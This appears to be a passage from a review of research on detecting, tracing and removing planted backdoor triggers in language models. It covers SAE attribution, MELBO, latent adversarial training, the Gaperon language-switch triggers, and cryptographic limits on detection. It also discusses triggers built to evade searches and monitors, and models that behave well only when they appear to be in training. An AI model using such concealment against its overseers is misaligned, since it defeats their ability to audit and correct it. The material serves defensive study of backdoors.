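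The simplest method, *SAE attribution*, starts with a batch of ordinary prompts and calculates the loss for the known reply. It then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and averages it over the prompts and the user's tokens. If g is this average and d_j is the direction of feature j, the feature's score is

a_j = −g·d_j.

A high score means that adding a little of the feature would make the reply more likely. One backward calculation per prompt scores all 131,000 features.

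The other methods train a vector, as MELBO does. *Supervised MELBO* looks for the vector that makes the known reply most likely, with a penalty on its size. *Supervised SAE-MELBO* builds the vector from SAE features. It chooses weights s_j to minimize

L(Σ s_j·d_j) + λ·Σ |s_j|,

where L is the loss for the reply when the tester adds the vector. The penalty, whose strength is λ, keeps most of the weights at or near zero, so the tester has only a short list of features to read.

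Qin and colleagues tried these methods on three models with planted triggers, one model with a false belief, and an unmodified Llama model.

| Setting | Condition to recover | SAE attribution | Supervised SAE-MELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit refusal | Fruit | Found, top two features | Found |
| Fruit and snow | Fruit and snow sports | Found in two steps | Found in one step |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic language | Related features in the top five | Found after tuning |
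| Banana warning | Peanut allergy | Not found | Not found |
| Two moons | Mars | One related feature, at one of three layers | Not found |

The fruit-refusal model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts about fruit. Qin and colleagues found the condition by attribution even when they supplied only the words "I won't answer", so the method did not depend on the word "fruit" in the reply.

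Qin and colleagues first ran attribution on the fruit-and-snow model using prompts about neither subject. The ten highest-scoring features either related to snow or had nothing to do with the trigger. When they then used prompts about snow, features for fruit appeared. Supervised MELBO found mostly snow and skiing features, with a fruit feature ranked ninth. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both conditions in its first vector, whose top three features included snow and fruit.

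The planted reply made this easier because it begins with "Snow". A snow feature would raise the probability of that word even in a model with no trigger, which may be why snow came first. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may be easier to recover when the reply is fixed or related to its trigger.

The astrology model was used for a blind test. Hua designed and trained it, and Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, supervised SAE-MELBO produced a short list of features. One concerned astrological signs and another divine guidance, but others concerned email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin tested which combinations of these features in a prompt set off the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with the language of divination.

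The internal search left only a small black-box search to do, though it did not identify the trigger by itself. The eight features on the published list form only 28 pairs. The word "pseudoscience" was also a strong hint, and a tester might have tried astrology without any access to the activations.

Knowing the planted reply seems to have been essential. Qin and colleagues also tried MELBO without a target reply, both in its original form and with SAE features. On the fruit-refusal model, the simplest of the three, the vectors sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts. Neither the vectors' features nor the steered answers revealed the trigger. Mack and Turner had counted a vector as a success if it produced the planted reply, which is easier than recovering the trigger.

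### What a known condition saves

The fruit-and-snow result suggests a general way to shorten the search, which is to supply one of the trigger's conditions in the prompt. This reduces a trigger of order k to one of order k − 1. If the trigger has two conditions, only one remains to be found, and the gradient can point to it directly.

This helps even if the model has learned a strict AND, because the tester then needs only a prompt that meets all but one of the conditions. In the earlier example with 1,000 subjects and five subjects per prompt, a tester needed about 50,000 prompts on average to include a particular pair. About one prompt in 100 contains at least one of the two, and attribution on that prompt could reveal the other. For a trigger of three subjects, the average number of prompts needed falls from nearly 17 million to about 17,000.

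The tester doesn't know which prompts are near misses, so someone has to check the suggestions. If the tester writes a new prompt for each of the ten highest-scoring features every time, the search for the pair takes about 1,100 prompts, which is still far fewer than 50,000. But this removes only one condition from the search, so a tester facing a strict trigger with eight conditions still has to search for seven.

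A looser model reduces the search much more, because the tester can find the conditions one at a time and add each to the prompts. Suppose the right feature always ranks in the top ten. Trying all ten at every step then takes at most 1,111 batches of prompts (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) for a trigger of order 4. By comparison, 131,000 features form about 10^19 sets of four.

The first step on the fruit-and-snow model worked even though the prompts met neither condition, so the search had some slope to follow. That slope could have come from a loosely learned trigger or from the word "Snow" in the reply, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Repeating it with an unrelated reply, such as "The meeting is on Thursday", would.

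### Where the supervised methods failed

Qin and colleagues used the banana model to test a less artificial condition. They trained it on invented documents that described a new risk from eating bananas for people with peanut allergies. The model then sometimes warned users about bananas, and the task was to identify the peanut allergy from that behavior.

Qin and colleagues ran attribution on the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas". The highest-scoring features included ones related to food safety and gluten, but also ones related to thunderstorms and programming syntax. The team then tried the step that had worked for fruit and snow, using prompts about dietary restrictions that didn't mention nuts. The top features were related to refusals instead of peanuts.

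Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. The steered text contained the answer, even though none of the vectors' leading features were labeled as related to peanuts. Qin and colleagues note that a tester could also have asked the model who should avoid bananas. A model with a hidden hiring bias would probably not answer such a question so openly.

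The researchers suggest several reasons for the failure. The fixed reply may have been a poor target because the model had its own way of phrasing the warning. They had also changed all the model's layers, which may have made SAEs trained on the original model less suitable. Partly to avoid this problem, they had trained the fruit, snow and astrology triggers into only the second half of the layers.

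To rule out the effects of further training, the researchers tested facts that an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already knew. They used 14 versions of the request "Name two moons" with the reply "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars, which those moons orbit. Attribution at layers 8, 16 and 24 found one related feature, for Martian minerals at layer 16, and the other nine in the top ten were unrelated. Supervised SAE-MELBO made the model give the reply, but none of the four vectors had a Mars feature in its top ten. A test with "I think, therefore I am" also failed to recover Descartes.

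These conditions have order 1, so the difficulty did not come from combining conditions. Finding a vector is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because the method found vectors that produced the chosen reply in the Llama model, where nobody had planted a trigger.

Qin and colleagues consider their work a proof of concept and have stopped pursuing it. The method succeeded on three deliberately simple models, which is little evidence of how often it would work in an audit.

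### Training the behavior away

A developer may be able to remove a behavior without learning its trigger. *Latent adversarial training* repeatedly perturbs the activations to provoke bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation.

Casper and colleagues split the model into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an output. The training objective is

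min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, yᵢ is the desired output, and L measures how far the model is from producing it. The inner step finds the perturbation δᵢ, no larger than ε, that increases L the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce L under these perturbations.

Searching activations that no input can produce is an advantage when testing for triggered behaviors. If no perturbation smaller than ε can make the model misbehave on a prompt, then no trigger that changes the activations by less than ε can either. In practice, the search for perturbations uses gradients and may miss the worst one, and a real trigger may change the activations by more than ε.

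Casper and colleagues had mixed results when they used latent training to remove planted triggers. For an image classifier, they compared it with training against changes to the input, using a score that combined ordinary accuracy with resistance to the triggers. When the trigger was a small patch, latent training improved the score 68% more than input-level training did, but when it was a natural feature of the image, the difference was only 1.5%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they planted eight keywords that each set off a nonsense reply. Latent training removed these triggers better than input-level training on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, both methods entrenched the triggers further.

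Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the inner step a target. Instead of causing any error, it looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful reply ỹᵢ most likely:

min_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ).

They used five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully when a prompt contained a keyword. Their own training used only a general collection of harmful text, without the exact keywords or the models' triggered replies. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method that teaches a model to prefer better replies over worse ones.

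The table gives the average score from a safety-rating model on prompts that contained the trigger. Higher is safer. In the last column, the training also used approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent training | With approximate triggers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
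| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", ordinary DPO left the score at −12.7, while latent training with approximate triggers raised it to 2.4. Latent training lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

The triggers still had some effect. After latent training without approximate triggers, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 on prompts without its keyword and 0.0 on prompts with it. The "SpyL4bb" model scored 3.9 without its keyword and 2.8 with it.

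Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method only on single-keyword triggers in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they go beyond their evidence when they present the method as a solution to the problem of sleeper agents. In principle, the number of conditions shouldn't matter, since the perturbation provokes the harmful reply directly, but they did not test this on a trigger that combines conditions.

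A developer who doesn't know the trigger would also have difficulty checking the result. The researchers could measure the remaining effect because they had the keywords. A developer without the keywords would see normal behavior before and after training, whether the training had removed, weakened or strengthened the trigger.

### Where the signal travels in the Gaperon models

Three studies from 2026 trace what happens between a trigger and the behavior it causes. They use Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the original training data. One sequence of three Latin words, nine tokens long, makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

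In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used *activation patching* to locate the trigger signal. They ran the model with the real trigger, saved its activations, and copied parts of them into a run with a fake Latin trigger. If a copied part made the French or German continuation more likely, it carried some of the signal. In models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, the trigger signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

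They then compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing a language in ordinary text. The two lists shared between three and six heads, when chance would give almost none. The trigger therefore worked partly through heads the model normally uses to choose a language. A search limited to unusual components could miss the trigger, and disabling the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary writing.

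*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, May 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the trigger into the last token's activations. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French. Corrupting the last token's activations at any layer tested almost eliminated the switch to French, but it could also make the output nonsensical.

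The trigger depended more on which Latin words were present than on their order. Five of the six word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, did so 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly disabled the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model assembles each word separately and adds the three results. If so, one or two of the words might produce a measurable part of the signal in the activations even when the output stays in English.

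That signal is hard to recognize in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish French from English. The classifiers correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer. But between layers 17 and 26, they classified triggered text as English, even though corrupting the signal in those layers would have prevented the switch to French. The signal appears to travel in a *subspace*, a set of directions in the activations, that the classifiers do not use.

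They describe this subspace as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. The geometric evidence for that is weak, because the French direction is poorly defined in those layers. But a tester searching the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger, whatever the exact angle.

In September 2026, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues tested whether SAEs could find the signal in *LLM Forensics*. They first trained SAEs on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Many of these features did not control the behavior. For example, features from the attention heads' outputs detected the French trigger, but removing them hardly reduced the switch to French.

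The features that did control the behavior came from the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Removing a selected group of these features cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature switched 89% of ordinary English prompts to French. Removing features also cut the German trigger's success rate, from 92% to zero. But adding any one of them to ordinary prompts never produced German, so a tester who only added features one at a time would have missed that backdoor.

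Antoun and colleagues then approximated a blind audit by training SAEs on text without triggers. At layer 15, they found one feature that switched 91% of ordinary prompts to French and another that switched 93% to German. Both were ordinary language features that did not reveal how the trigger worked, although they looked like successful discoveries.

The SAEs had lost most of the trigger's signal. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked, before they had removed any features. At layer 26, the reconstruction preserved the triggers better, and removing features cut the French success rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. But the best feature at that layer was still poor at detecting the French trigger.

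An SAE trained on ordinary text is likely to learn features for common concepts such as fruit and snow, but unlikely to learn one for a rare Latin phrase. Qin and colleagues' attribution method can only identify conditions for which the SAE has a feature. A vector that can point in any direction can capture signals the SAE leaves out, but the tester then has no labels linking the vector to an input.

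## Triggers that no practical search can find

Trigger inversion and searches of a model's activations both depend on the weights holding usable information about the trigger, which isn't guaranteed. For example, anyone can read the full code of a password check that stores only a hash without learning the password that triggers it.

A well-designed system stores a *hash* of a user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from text. Calculating one takes well under a millisecond, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a good hash to the text. Suppose a program has a hidden branch that deletes all files if the hash of the program's input equals a stored number. A tester who reads the code learns that there is a trigger, where the program checks for it and what it does, but not which input it is. The tester has to guess, and close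 guesses don't help because changing one letter produces an unrelated hash.

The tester may still be able to guess the trigger. If it combines four known factors, each with ten possible values, the tester can hash all 10,000 candidates in seconds. But if it consists of 12 words picked at random from a list of 100,000, there are 10^60 candidates, and a tester making a trillion guesses a second could not try them all in the lifetime of the universe. The tester could also delete the hidden branch without knowing the trigger, but a neural network may have no recognizable branch to delete.

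Cryptographic results extend this to some learned models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls training can plant special inputs that no efficient search will find, even with access to all the weights.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to recognize the trigger when someone uses it, not find it in advance. An attacker has to send the trigger to get the bad behavior, so the defender can examine that one input instead of searching through every combination.

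They describe this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
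4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new ordinary input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and must accept or reject the input.

A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The defender's chances depend on the trigger being random. Suppose there are 16 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker picks the function that outputs 1 on input 5, and the trigger, drawn at random, is input 11. The original function outputs 0 on input 11, so the backdoored one must output 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1. This strategy fails only if the input is 5, so it wins 15 times out of 16.

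Suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing either function. The attacker can make the original function output 1 on input 11 and the backdoored function output 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender sees a function that outputs 1 in a random place, together with an unrelated random input, and can do no better than guessing at random. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the rule against seeing the trigger first is the least realistic one in the game.

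### Why extra conditions can help the defender

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the class's *VC dimension*, d, which measures how flexible the class is. d is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. In the 16-input example, d is 1, because no function in the class outputs 1 on more than one input.

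Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also proved that no defender can guarantee a probability above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 50%, whichever is larger, since guessing wins half the time. The defender therefore wins reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by learning to predict the original function's output. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses it to predict the output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

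For example, if d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and at least an 80% chance of containing none on which the two functions differ. A sample of that size is also large enough for learning to predict the original function's output with an error rate of at most 0.5%. If ε were much larger, a sample small enough to avoid the altered inputs would be too small to learn from.

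A joint trigger fits the game if the attacker takes k of the random input's conditions and changes the output whenever they all hold. With ten equally likely values per factor, ε is 10^−k. Each extra condition makes a black-box search ten times longer, but it also makes ε ten times smaller, which helps the defender. For a class with d = 1,000:

| Order k | Average random tests to find the trigger | Defender's guaranteed chance of winning |
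|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 85% |
| 6 | 1 million | 98.5% |
| 8 | 100 million | 99.985% |

The defender needs a good prediction of normal behavior and a monitor that checks every input, rather than a search. Both are demanding for a language model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), puts a neural network's VC dimension at roughly its number of parameters. By that estimate, a 95% guarantee for a model with 8 billion parameters would require a trigger rarer than one input in 2.4 trillion. Learning usually works much better than such bounds suggest, and ARC expects the defense to benefit equally.

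False alarms are another problem. In the example with d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the proof allows the defender to reject up to 1% of ordinary inputs. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could have ten million false alarms each day.

### When computing time is limited

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in *polynomial time*, where doubling the length of the input multiplies the running time by at most a fixed factor. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence below 100%, provided ε is small enough.

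Any class that is efficiently *PAC learnable* is also efficiently defendable. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an algorithm can use a manageable number of examples to find, with high probability, a function that is nearly always right. The defender uses the same voting strategy with this algorithm. The proof requires 600 votes for 95% confidence, each from a newly trained model, which would be impractical for a large language model.

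Defending against backdoors can also be possible for functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved this for functions that behave like random tables, in a setting where every program can consult the same random function. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no near-copy of the original to use as a backdoored version.

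Efficient defense is impossible for programs in general under two cryptographic assumptions, that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists. One-way functions are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two behave identically, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart. Under these assumptions, an attacker can make two programs that differ on a single input. Even given the full program and the trigger, an efficient defender can tell which of the two it has barely better than chance. The theorem concerns circuits of logic gates, which ARC considers about as expressive as neural networks.

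The password check is much easier to catch at run time than by searching for the password. When the right password arrives, a monitor can detect the successful comparison and the program entering the hidden branch. A hash hides the trigger from someone searching for it, but evading a monitor also requires disguising the check.

### A worked defense for decision trees

A *decision tree* asks a series of yes/no questions and gives its answer at a *leaf*, where the questions end. Suppose there are 20 yes/no factors, with every combination equally likely. The original tree asks two questions, so it has four leaves, each at depth 2. An attacker plants a trigger by replacing one leaf with 18 further questions that pick out a single combination. The new tree has 22 leaves, and the trigger's leaf is at depth 20. Finding it by random testing would take about a million tests on average.

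The defender counts the questions that the tree asks about the input, which gives the depth of the leaf it reaches. For trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects the input if the fraction of all inputs that reach that leaf, 2^−depth, is at most δ/s. With 22 leaves and δ = 5%, that limit is 1/440, so the defender rejects any input that reaches depth 9 or more. No input gets past depth 2 in the original tree, while the trigger reaches depth 20, so the defender is always right in this example.

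An honest tree could also have some deep leaves. But each leaf over the limit receives at most one input in 440, so 22 of them receive at most 5% of inputs in total. The attacker can't easily avoid detection by using a shallower leaf. If the trigger reached a leaf at depth 8 in both trees, the trees would disagree on every input that reached both leaves, or at least one in 65,536 inputs. The proof requires them to disagree on fewer than one in about 194,000.

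This check takes one run of the tree and no examples of normal behavior. The example shows how recognition works, but recognition isn't the only option here, because a tester could find the deep leaf in advance by reading such a small tree. Christiano and colleagues call defenses of this kind *mechanistic* because they use the way a function reaches its output.

Searching for rare internal signals can fail to find a trigger, as an example from Thomas Read shows. Suppose a formula with 20 yes/no inputs should output 1 only when the last two are both 1. A backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first 19 are all 1, which changes the output for one combination in about a million. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a signal that is on only when the first 19 inputs are all 1. Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time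 in eight. No individual gate then receives an unusual input when the trigger arrives, although rewriting the formula might expose the trigger. A search for rare activations in a language model could miss a trigger for the same reason.

### Filtering prompts and removing triggers

A monitor that reads only the prompt has less information than Christiano's defender. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can block all harmful requests. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the result applies to filters that use substantially less computation than the model they protect. It therefore doesn't rule out a monitor that uses as much computation as the model or reads its activations.

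Another option is to make the trigger harmless without recognizing it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) formally defines both approaches, detection and mitigation. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares mitigation to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

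The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to some sums. Suppose an attacker has planted a wrong answer to 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the two results, 57 + 25. This gives the right answer, 82, without asking for 37 + 45. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

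Unlike Christiano's game, the method allows the attacker to choose the trigger, and it doesn't need the model's weights. But it requires the true answers to have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class that includes small decision trees. The method doesn't yet apply to language models because nobody knows how to split a request for computer code, for example, into random requests whose answers combine into the right program.

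### Would training produce a hash-like condition?

One reply to these impossibility results is that ordinary training would never produce anything like a hash. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives the best evidence for this. If an attacker plants a trigger rule only through examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers, and the model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way.

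Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hash-like rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With 10,000 training triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy under the simple rule and 50% to 51% under the hash-like one. They reached 82% to 87% on the hash-like rule's training examples, so they had memorized those without learning the rule. Defenders trained on the same number of labeled examples did about as well as the attackers on the simple rule and no better than chance on the hash-like one.

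Even with the weights, a tester may not find every planted trigger. Kaneko's defender starts with labeled examples of the trigger, which testers usually lack. Kaneko also tried to obtain these examples from the model itself, using triggers that required one to ten strings to appear together. A trigger-inversion method, given the planted reply, proposed likely inputs, and the model's responses supplied the labels. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than it did with correct labels. For three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many as with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The successes with up to eight strings suggest that these models gave the search some partial signal, since a strict AND would have given it almost none.

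The proof also doesn't cover someone who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training, or a model that checks its trigger with an outside tool. An agent that can run code could calculate a real hash, so it would only have to learn to compare the result with a stored number. Even without tools, a capable model might act only when a prompt contains the prime factors of a particular huge number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester who knew the number still couldn't find them.

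Some hard-to-find inputs can arise without an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that certain honestly trained networks contain pairs of different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, and that no efficient search can find these pairs. The networks have a fixed random first layer and other restrictions, and the pairs are not triggers for harmful behavior. The researchers also point out that cryptography normally depends on rigid arithmetic, which is hard to learn from noisy data. Accidental triggers in language models are therefore unlikely to be cryptographically hidden, though they may still be hard to find.

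ARC likewise thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the precise obfuscation in its proof, but points out that trained networks are already largely unreadable to people. It also doubts that the voting defense would work on a model that learned to behave well only when it appears to be in training, because the trigger would not be random and retraining could reproduce the problem. A developer has one advantage over the defender in the game, since the developer has a record of how training produced the model. In ARC's impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily recognize the trigger.
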